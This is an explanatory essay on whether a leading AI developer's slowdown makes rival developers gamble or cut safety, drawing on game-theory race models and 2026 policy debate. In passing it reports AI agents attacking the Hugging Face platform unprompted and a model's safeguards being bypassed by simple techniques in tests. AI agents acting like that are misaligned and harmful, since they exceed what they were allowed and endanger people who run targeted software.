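# Does delay by the leading AI developer change how much risk its followers take?

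## What it means for a leader to delay and a follower to take risks

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. They compete hard, and at any given time one of them is ahead. In 2026 the heads of several of these companies began to argue for slowing down, saying that AI was improving faster than their ability to make it safe. Whether a slowdown by the leading company would reduce the danger depends heavily on how the companies behind it would respond, and people disagree about whether they would take more risks or fewer.

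Suppose one developer (the leader) is six months ahead of its nearest rival (the follower). The leader announces that it will stop training new models for three months and spend the time on safety research. The follower can carry on as before and end up closer. It can decide that first place is now within reach, and stake most of its computers on an untested idea or skip some safety tests to save a few weeks. Or it can take more care than it had planned, because it is no longer losing ground. The leader gets three months of safety research in every case, but how dangerous the follower becomes in the meantime depends on which response it chooses.

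### What a leader can slow down

Delay means any choice by the leader to advance more slowly than it could, including a full pause. A leader's options depend on how it can use its compute, meaning its chips, data centres and electricity. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a model of an AI race between two countries, lists three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. A chip can serve only one of these uses at a time. So a leader can pause training, or it can keep every chip in use but move some from capability research to safety research. It can also finish a model and delay its release. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses "pacing" to mean running research below its top speed, for example by capping its compute, while continuing to deploy AI.

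The length of a pause is a poor guide to how long it delays AI progress. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Holding up a pretraining run (the long first stage of training a model) for six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. By contrast, if the developer always waited 14 days before using a new model for AI research, this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months. The uncertainty around all these medians is wide,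 but if they are roughly right, a follower that expected a six-week pretraining pause to postpone dangerous capabilities by six weeks would overestimate the delay by a factor of 14 or more.

Followers can also see some kinds of delay much more easily than others. A held-back release is easy to see, at least when the leader announces it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe one such case at their employer Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But holding back a release mainly delays public access. The developer can keep using the model in its own research and pull further ahead.

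A training pause is harder to observe. Outsiders learn of it from the company, or guess months later when the next model is late. Moving compute from capability to safety is almost invisible outside the company, and a rival cannot easily tell it apart from a run of bad luck or a secret effort to speed up. A delay that nobody can see still narrows the gap, but followers cannot deliberately respond to it. They respond to their belief about the leader's pace, which may be badly out of date.

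### Three measures of distance

"Six months ahead" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity starts to matter once the leader stops. Gan separates three quantities that people often run together:

- The capability gap is the distance between the two developers on some scale of ability at a given moment.
- The calendar lag is the time that has passed since the leader was where the follower is now.
- The catch-up time is how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead.

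If the follower retraces the leader's path at the same steady pace, it covers half the distance during the three-month stop. The capability gap halves, and the catch-up time falls from six months to three. The calendar lag is still six months, because the follower is now where the leader was three months before stopping, and the leader stopped three months ago. It stays at six months until the follower draws level. Journalists usually quote the calendar lag, which is the only one of the three measures that a pause does not change.

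Real followers probably don't move at a steady pace. Part of their progress comes from diffusion, the flow of the leader's knowledge to them through publication, imitation, staff moves or theft, and this slows as they get closer because there is less left to learn. In Gan's main scenario, a follower with a calendar lag of six months therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The table shows the effect of the three-month stop for both kinds of follower, starting from a capability gap of 100. The right-hand column uses Gan's simpler equation, in which the follower's own research runs at constant speed.

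| | Follower at a steady pace | Follower that relies on diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | falls from 100 to 50 | falls from 100 to 59 |
| Calendar lag | stays at 6 months | rises from 6 to 6.5 months |
| Catch-up time | falls from 6 to 3 months | falls from 12 to 9 months |

Gan took the 12-month catch-up time and a lead of four to eight months from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters estimated both by judgment. The catch-up time also depends on the follower's compute. If Gan's follower had as much compute as the leader and were six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Catch-up time can also shrink while the capability gap stays the same. If both countries stopped capability research but kept installing chips, a follower that broke the agreement would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

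### Gambling and safety-cutting

"Taking more risk" also means two things. Gambling is choosing an approach with a wider range of outcomes, good and bad, to improve the chance of overtaking. Safety-cutting is spending less on safety to move faster, which raises the chance of a disaster.

Gambling and cutting safety often go together, but a follower can do one without the other. It might gamble by putting most of its compute into a training method that nobody has tried at scale, and still test the resulting model as thoroughly as it ever did. Another follower might drop the testing but avoid gambling by copying the leader's known recipe step by step, which makes its progress easy to predict.

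A short pause by the leader can make a gamble attractive to a follower, while a longer pause can make it unnecessary. In an invented example, the follower is six months behind and has a tested method that reliably yields three months' worth of progress in three months. It also has an untested idea with a one-in-five chance of yielding seven months' worth in the same time, and otherwise nothing. On average the idea yields 1.4 months' worth, less than half as much as the tested method. If the leader keeps working, the follower needs more than nine months' worth of progress to get ahead, and neither option can yield that much. If the leader pauses for three months, the follower needs more than six, which only the untested idea could yield. If the leader pauses for seven months, the tested method is enough to take the lead.

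When a gamble fails, the follower has wasted its compute, and its investors and staff bear most of the loss. Outsiders are in more danger when a gamble succeeds. Gan defines the hazard as the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. He divides it into the danger of having a model of a given capability in use and the danger of training a stronger one with unknown properties. A sudden leap in capability brings a lot of this second danger at once, before safety research has had time to reduce it.

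When a developer cuts safety to move faster, most of the danger falls on other people. In September 2026, Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can also build complete cyberattacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The attacks would harm people who run the targeted software, few of whom are Zhipu's customers. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in the comparison. The tests also don't show why the safeguards were weak, so they don't prove that Zhipu cut safety to catch up, let alone that it did so because Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back.

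### The position in December 2026

Anthropic leads narrowly by public measures. Its Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on a capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). On 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* had reported Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the same index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The leader's nearest followers are thus other American companies that are level or weeks behind, and a single release can change which company leads.

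The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures a model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because the model stayed the same.

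The size of the gap also depends on the skill. In cybersecurity, Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. For general capabilities, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a gap of five points on Epoch AI's main index on 1 September, compared with an average of eight points, or about four months.

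All of these figures are calendar lags or capability gaps between publicly available models, not catch-up times. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. Theft would shorten the lag. Parrack argues that the American lead is close to illusory as long as China could close most of it overnight by stealing a model or training on its outputs. He puts more weight on compute, where he estimates an American advantage of about nine to one. Bogaart and colleagues similarly report that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%.

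### Amodei's essays and the reply

What to do with such a lead became a practical question in September 2026, when Dario Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei runs Anthropic, which was the leading developer or one of the top two, so the proposal to delay came from a leader. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, according to Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Martin adds that none of the companies wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Anthropic had earlier said that a pause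 by one company alone "would change who the front-runner is", according to a press report quoted by Stephen Downes (2026) in a commentary on Amodei's essay, also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He says that pacing doesn't mean halting, and that if companies do it together they can keep both their commercial position and America's lead. But he says democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over China, or Chinese projects could pull ahead, a limit that Stefan Bauschard (2026) reports and criticises in *The Race to What?*. Those projects, Amodei writes, "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing".

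Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, which is longer than a lead of three to seven months. Even if "lead" means catch-up time, and one accepts the 12 months in Gan's scenario, the lead covers only the low end of that range. The rest of the delay has to come from slowing China down or getting its agreement.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He concedes that although the leading company has the most power to pull others towards good safety practices, its being in front also speeds up the whole field. He proposes legislation that would include the 60-to-90-day waiting period, and commits Anthropic to trying a 14-day one. He is less worried about rivals catching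 up than the September limit suggests. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his view as being that there are other ways to restrain China, and that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

The AI Futures Project replied the next day that this was not enough. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The project would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that America is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, America should resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Much of the dispute is therefore about how a follower would interpret a leader's delay. Lifland hopes China would see it as an invitation to negotiate, while Amodei, in setting his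 limit, treats it as giving up ground.

### Three answers

Followers may take more risk when the leader delays, because a smaller gap gives them a better chance of finishing first. A developer that thinks it can win by a few weeks has a reason to cut those weeks from testing, or to try a gamble that previously would not have gained enough time to overtake the leader.

Followers may take less risk if the leader delays. A follower that is far behind and losing ground has only gambles that are unlikely to succeed, and delay gives it time to catch up through ordinary work. Bauschard relays an extreme version of this worry: if Beijing came to believe that American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

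Followers may also not respond to the leader's delay. If so, they already go as fast as their chips, money and talent allow and set their safety standards for their own reasons, so the delay changes little except the distance between them and the leader. Gan assumes this in his model. Unless an agreement binds the follower, it runs at full speed and learns about safety at half the leader's normal rate, whatever the leader does.

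## The view that delay makes the race closer and followers less careful

In 2023 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman concluded that the world would be worse off if a safety-conscious leader slowed down on its own well before AI became dangerous. He cared mainly about who builds the first critical systems, meaning AI powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe if it pursues the wrong goals, and about how much time that developer has for safety work just before deploying them. A leader that slows alone postpones those systems only slightly, because everyone else carries on, and it falls behind, so a less careful developer builds them. The leader also uses up time it could have saved for the period just before deployment, when Stein-Perlman expected safety research to be much more productive.

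A smaller lead also puts more developers near the frontier. Each additional developer could make a fatal mistake and makes agreement harder to reach. Stein-Perlman opposed an early slowdown even if all the leading developers joined it, because it would use up their joint lead over the rest. But he thought a joint slowdown just before critical systems were developed would be great.

On this argument, delay raises the danger even if followers keep the same standards, because those standards then apply to the most capable AI in the world. This holds only if the leader is more careful than the developers behind it. Stein-Perlman thought in 2023 that it was, and called this lucky. But every developer can believe that it is more careful than those behind it, and as Lawfare points out, each one that does will conclude that it should keep going.

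Anthropic (2026) makes this argument in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. Anthropic has a financial interest in this conclusion because it earns its money at the frontier, though that doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

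A second, stronger claim is that followers themselves become less careful as the race gets closer. The case for it comes mostly from game theory.

### How a lead pays for safety

The simplest model is in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that hits everyone equally.

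A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead of the follower by an amount Δ. The leader picks a safety level s, and the follower has two options:

- It can overtake, by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth.
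- It can stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower.

The follower does at least as well by staying behind when (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e without being overtaken, or complete safety if Δ ≥ e. It has no reason to choose less, since it will win anyway and would prefer not to cause a disaster.

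If e = 0.5, the leader's capability is 1.0 and the follower's is 0.6, then the lead is 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the leader then stops advancing until the follower reaches 0.8, the lead halves to 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.4, and the chance of disaster triples to 60%.

If the lead had instead shrunk from 1.0 to 0.5, the leader could have stayed completely safe throughout. In this model, delay reduces safety only once the lead is smaller than e, so a leader facing mild rivals can safely give up much more of its lead than one facing bitter rivals.

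The 60% comes entirely from the leader's behavior, because the leader wins both before and after, and only the winner's safety counts. The follower forces the leader to hurry but never gets to build anything. So the model gives a good reason to think that a close race is dangerous, but no reason to think that the follower causes the disaster.

It does support Stein-Perlman's worry about the number of competitors. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams alone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. There too, more firms means more speed and a higher risk of catastrophe when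 the technology arrives. However, a leader that delays makes existing competitors more relevant rather than creating new ones.

The effect also depends on the teams knowing how close they are. Armstrong and colleagues solved a version in which each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, each sets its safety at its capability divided by 1 + e. In the example above, the leader's safety stays at 0.67 when the follower catches up, because the leader doesn't know. The follower's safety rises from 0.40 to 0.53, because a more capable team expects to win more often and so has more to lose from a disaster of its own making. The leader still wins, and the chance of disaster stays at 33%.

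So a delay that outsiders can't see, such as moving chips from capability research to safety research, should not make rivals rush. A public pause might, especially if rivals can also see how fast the follower is catching up.

### How much a small advantage is worth

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves a lot of luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but made the result depend partly on chance. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the *decisiveness* of the race.

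When m is zero, each developer has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its advantage. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 62% at m = 5, 73% at m = 10 and over 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

Decisiveness matters because it determines how much a developer gains by cutting safety. If a small gain in speed hardly changes the odds of winning, a developer has little reason to risk a disaster for it. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier draft about AI, Emery, Park and Trager suggest that the race will be more decisive if progress comes mainly from giving known algorithms more computing power, and less decisive if nobody knows which algorithms will work.

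Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries kept publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough that the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily on the project and carried out the first test in 1945, although Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

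When states learn one another's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, but both cut safety sharply if they are close. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (m). In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. A leader that visibly lets a distant follower catch up moves the race from a wide gap, where states compete less, to a narrow one, where both cut safety sharply.

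The claim that "both cut safety sharply" holds exactly in the limit where decisiveness is unlimited. The leader's safety is then Δ/e and the follower's is (1 − e) times that, so halving the lead halves both. When decisiveness is finite, the leader's and follower's safety can change differently. The table shows what happens when a lead of 0.4 shrinks to 0.2. The first row uses the published formulas, and the others come from solving the model's equations numerically for particular cases.

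| Enmity | Decisiveness | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | unlimited | 0.80 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.20 | 20% to 60% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.77 to 0.53 | 0.51 to 0.41 | 29% to 51% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.00 to 0.89 | 0.78 to 0.78 | 6% to 15% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.63 to 0.52 | 0.36 to 0.39 | 46% to 53% |

In every row, the leader becomes less careful and the chance of disaster goes up. The follower becomes less careful only in the first two rows, stays equally careful in the third, and becomes slightly more careful in the last.

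As the leader cuts safety, the follower finds a win by the leader less attractive and tries harder to prevent it. But the follower also has a better chance of winning than before, and since its precautions matter only if it wins, they are now worth more to it. The first effect is weak when enmity is high, because a bitter rival gets little from the leader's success however safe the leader is.

The third row also shows the size of the effect Stein-Perlman describes. The follower takes the same care as before, but its chance of winning rises from 29% to 40%. Since it is less careful than the leader, this explains some of the extra danger, and the rest comes from the leader's haste.

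Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This seems right for AI, since a follower's model can do harm whether or not it came first. As the loser's safety matters more, both sides invest less in safety because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, and the chance of disaster rises.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the launch of Sputnik as a historical example of a close race in public view. The United States had not been hurrying, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, it rushed its own satellite programme. A launch failed in December and another succeeded in January. The race for long-range missiles was more secretive. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues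 attribute this to secrecy, and argue that there might have been no dangerous race if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed its real strength.

These cases show that governments react to where they think they stand, but they are weak evidence about delay because in neither did a leader slow down. The United States sped up because its rival seemed to have surged ahead, which is closer to the opposite situation. Care also may not return when the pressure lifts. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite former US defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg's point that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

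### When catching up is the trigger

In both of those models, everyone chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that runs over time, so a follower can wait.

Two states are learning about a technology, with three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state has a fixed chance of moving up a level and decides whether to use the technology now or wait. Using it at the limit of the state's knowledge carries the *full risk* of a disaster, and using a version one level below carries a smaller *partial risk*. A state that reaches level three can use the technology safely and win. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is again enmity and lies between 0 and 1.

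Stafford and colleagues compare a race where the leader is at level two and the follower at level one to a race where both are at level two. A follower at level one has no cautious option, because anything it uses is at the limit of what it understands. At level two, it can use something as capable as what it had at level one while taking only the partial risk.

The outcome depends on enmity multiplied by what the paper calls low-tech performance, which is the chance that a single attempt with level-one technology ends the race, in victory or disaster. We call this product the temptation.

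- If the temptation is at most twice the partial risk, nobody uses the technology before level three. There is no risk in a gap or in a tie.
- If the temptation is above that but not above a certain threshold, the follower holds off while it is behind. Once it catches up, both states use the cautious version. A tie is more dangerous than a gap.
- If the temptation is above the threshold, the follower doesn't wait. It uses the technology while still behind, at the full risk. A gap is more dangerous than a tie.

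The threshold is between two values. One is twice the partial risk. The other is the chance that an attempt at level two ends the race, minus the difference between full and partial risk. Stafford and colleagues prove the pattern when the partial risk is low, the full risk is intermediate, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. Their calculations show much the same pattern over a wider range of cases and with three competitors. When a game has several equilibria, they always use the one with the least risk, so their results are best cases.

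The first boundary is the point at which two level states stop waiting. If both wait, each loses half the time, so its expected loss is e/2. An early attempt ends the race with probability p, which removes that share of the expected loss but adds the partial risk. The attempt is worth making when p × e/2 exceeds the partial risk, or equivalently when p × e exceeds twice the partial risk. In the paper's main illustration, the partial risk is 1% and the full risk is 11%. If one attempt in ten ended the race, two level states would stop waiting at any enmity above 0.2.

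The middle case is the best theoretical support for the view that delay makes followers less careful, because catching up changes the follower's own conduct. If the leader pauses and a moderately hostile follower draws level, the follower starts using a technology it had left alone. But it uses the cautious version, and the leader now uses it too, if it didn't already.

In the third case, the same pause would make things safer, because a follower that catches up can replace its reckless attempt with a cautious one, as the next section discusses. But the follower may be dangerous while it is catching up. Stafford and colleagues note that a hostile follower too weak to win even by cutting corners is relatively harmless, and that it becomes more reckless as it gains on the leader. A pause long enough to make such a follower capable of winning by cutting corners, but too short for it to draw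 level, would be the worst of the three cases.

"Waiting" in this model means holding back a technology while continuing to learn about it, which resembles a delayed release more than a halt to research. The leader is more willing to wait if it expects a follower that catches up to use only the cautious version, because it then loses less by being caught. A halt to research would also postpone the third level, where the technology is safe, unless safety research continued.

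Sharing the results of that research can raise the risk of disaster. In one of the paper's examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states avoid the most powerful version they could build as long as its risk of disaster is above about 20%. If research lowers that risk to just under 17%, the only equilibrium is for both to use it at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster jumps. A large enough improvement still makes everyone safer. But if the leader paused briefly, made a modest safety advance and shared it, followers could become more willing to take risks without their AI becoming much safer.

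### From a close race to a careless follower

In the calculations so far, delay meant that the follower gained capability while the leader stood still. But a leader can also fall behind because it takes more precautions. In the first model, this is a different move and has a different result.

In the earlier example, with the leader at 1.0, the follower at 0.6 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's equilibrium safety was 0.8 and the follower's was 0.4. If the leader instead insists on complete safety whatever its rival does, its score drops to zero, and the follower can overtake with a safety level just under 0.6. The follower will do so because winning is then worth almost 0.6 to it and losing only 0.5. Although the follower is more careful than before, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to just over 40%, because the follower now builds the AI instead of the leader.

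This is Stein-Perlman's argument again, and in it no one responds carelessly. It also suggests that delay can put the world in more danger even if followers don't take more risk, or the reverse.

The encouraging half of that result also appears in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where each side's best safety level rises with its rival's. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, which could leave all of them better off. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing, and a rival that suspects the pause is temporary, or that the leader is secretly still training, has no reason to slow down.

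The effect of delay also depends on how much closer the race can get. In the models, two level competitors in a perfectly decisive race take no precautions at all, so delay cannot make them less careful. Anthropic and OpenAI are almost level, yet Claude's safeguards held up far better than GLM-5.3's in Anthropic's own tests. Either this race is far from perfectly decisive, or companies have reasons for care that the models leave out, such as customers, lawsuits and the beliefs of their staff. Either would weaken the link between a smaller gap and less safety. If one of the leading American companies delays, that is more likely to change which of them leads than how close the race is.

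A delay could narrow the gap much more between American and Chinese developers, who are months apart. Enmity is probably also highest between them, and when enmity is high, these models give the least support to the claim that delay makes followers less careful. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, when enmity is at its maximum and decisiveness is unlimited, the follower's safety is zero at any distance, so delay can't lower it. With less decisiveness, the follower's safety can rise as the gap closes. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a hostile and capable follower is already skimping on safety before the leader slows down.

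The claim applies best where a follower is only moderately hostile, can see the gap closing, and has so far held back because it was behind. Even then, the models predict only that the follower will cut safety. They don't show whether a follower that is catching up would stake its compute on an untested idea, because none of them lets a developer choose between predictable and unpredictable research.

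## The view that delay gives followers less reason to gamble

Long before anyone modelled an AI race, economists studied how competing firms in general choose between predictable and unpredictable research. They repeatedly found that the firm behind takes the bigger gambles. If the same is true of AI, a leader that lets its followers catch up takes away their reason to gamble. A separate argument reaches a similar conclusion but doesn't depend on how far behind the followers are. Developers hurry partly because they expect their rivals to hurry, so a leader that visibly holds back should reassure them.

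### Why firms gamble when they are behind

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, models an endless race in which each firm chooses between steady progress and more variable progress. Under certain conditions, the leader chooses the steady technology and the laggard the risky one. Cabral presents this as a formal version of the idea in sport that the losing side has nothing to lose. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, an older model with two firms and two stages of innovation, the follower is also more likely to pick the riskier of two paths that require the same effort on average.

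Some invented figures show why. Suppose a firm's position in a race determines its chance of ending up dominant. The chance is 5% if the firm is three steps behind and 95% if it is three steps ahead, and the middle column of the table gives the chances in between. A firm can hold its position or take an even bet on moving one step up or down.

| Position | Chance if it holds | Chance if it bets |
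|---|---|---|
| Two steps behind | 10% | 12.5% |
| One step behind | 20% | 30% |
| Level | 50% | 50% |
| One step ahead | 80% | 70% |
| Two steps ahead | 90% | 87.5% |

A firm one step behind would gain 30 percentage points by drawing level and lose only 10 by slipping further back, so it should gamble. The leader would lose 30 points if the follower drew level and gain only 10 by extending its lead, so it should play safe. If the leader pauses until the two are level, the follower no longer has a reason to gamble.

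But closing part of the gap can increase the benefit of gambling. A pause that brings a follower from two steps behind to one raises the benefit from 2.5 points to 10. Something similar happens in any race where a firm is almost sure to lose when far behind and almost sure to win when far ahead, because one more step makes little difference at either extreme. A pause may therefore have to bring the follower nearly level before it reduces gambling.

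Even if delay lets followers draw level with the leader, they may still gamble. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson 2004, final version 2007) models two firms whose choices affect how much their relative position varies, but not its average direction. Firms that care enough about the future play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under a further condition, however, both firms take risks when neither is far ahead, and one of them quickly becomes dominant.

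Two level firms both have reason to gamble only if each would gain more from moving a step ahead than it would lose from falling a step behind. That can't happen in the table, where the two firms' chances always add up to 100%. It can happen when level firms compete away each other's profits. If two level firms earn 30 each, while a firm one step ahead earns 80 and its rival 10, each could gain 50 or lose 20, so both should gamble. This may well describe the leading AI companies, which are nearly level and sell to the same customers. If it does, a pause that lets another developer catch up with them would not stop that developer from gambling.

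### Why a follower avoids the leader's path

A follower can also gamble by trying something different from the leader, even if the alternative is less promising. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) gives the example of two laboratories working on superconductors, each with a fixed budget and a choice of which ceramic to test. If both test the same ceramic, both succeed or both fail, and the gap between them stays the same. The follower can catch up only by testing a different ceramic.

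Suppose that one material works 50% of the time and another 40%, and that gaining a step is worth twice as much to the follower as losing a step would cost it. If the leader tests the better material and the follower the worse one, there are two ways for the gap to change:

- The follower succeeds and the leader fails, with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%.
- The leader succeeds and the follower fails, with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

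Testing the worse material is therefore worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.1 to the follower, while copying the leader is worth nothing. The follower prefers the worse material even though testing it leaves the follower further behind on average. The leader wants to copy the follower to protect its lead, so both have to choose unpredictably. In equilibrium, the leader tests the better material 80% of the time and the follower tests it 20% of the time. If the worse material worked less than a third of the time and the stakes stayed the same, both would always test the better one.

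In this model, a complete stop by the leader immediately removes the follower's motive to gamble, however large the gap, because copying the leader's choice no longer keeps the follower equally far behind. The follower then does best by testing the more promising path. The effect after the leader resumes is less clear. Cabral's main result covers only leaders so far ahead that a bigger lead would earn them nothing more, and he notes that at smaller gaps the follower may catch up on average. But he also proves that if firms are patient enough and the one ahead always earns more, the follower favors the less promising path at any gap. Under those conditions, a pause that only narrowed the gap would change little once it ended.

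The AI race differs from this model in at least two ways. It has more than two competitors, which Cabral suspects complicates things a lot. In a sailing race between two boats, the one in front can protect its lead by copying every move of the one behind, but it can't copy a whole fleet. An AI follower that stays on the leader's path can also learn from what the leader publishes, sells or leaks. The model leaves out this learning, so it probably overstates how often followers take a different path.

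None of these models includes a disaster, either. A firm whose gamble fails loses its own position, and firms have no safety budget to cut. The models therefore can't be used to answer the main objection to letting followers catch up, which is that a closer follower has more to gain from cutting safety. Both effects could easily occur together. A follower that had nearly caught up might abandon a long-shot training method and also cancel its safety tests.

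### How restraint could reassure rivals

Reassurance directly reduces followers' reason to cut safety. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competition pushes firms from safety towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, reports Wioletta Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

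When every firm has more resources, AGI arrives sooner. It is also safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, but more dangerous if the number is above it.

Firms that race only because the others do would all prefer a slower race, so one firm's convincing commitment to caution should slow the others too. UChicago Harris reports that a cautious government project could have a similar effect. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitments and projects like these help only in some environments.

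A simple calculation suggests that it matters how far apart the rivals are. Suppose that the leader has an 8% chance of finishing in any given month and the follower 2%, so the follower finishes first 20% of the time. If the leader halves its pace, that rises to 33%. The follower's choices then change in two ways:

- Stopping for one month to run safety tests costs it 1.3 points of its chance of winning, down from 1.6, because the leader is less likely to finish during that month.
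- Moving staff from safety to speed for good becomes more rewarding. If this raised its monthly chance of finishing from 2% to 3%, it would gain 9.5 points, up from 7.3.

When the leader slows down, a follower far behind loses less by pausing for a single round of tests, but it gains more by permanently shrinking its safety team. If the two start level, the slowdown favors care in both respects. For example, if each has a 2% chance per month of finishing and one halves its pace, the other loses less by pausing to test. It also gains less by moving safety staff to raise its monthly chance to 3%, because the move adds 8.3 percentage points to its chance of finishing first instead of 10. Restraint by Anthropic should therefore reassure OpenAI more reliably than it reassures a developer much further back.

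Whether rivals slow down also depends on how many there are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that start level. Each has a business that survives unless there is a catastrophe, and they all compete for an additional prize. When one lab slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times one lab's business, where N is the number of labs. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. With two labs, the other lab slows down whatever the prize is worth. With three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times one lab's business for the others to slow down, with four more than eight times, and with five more than 15 times.

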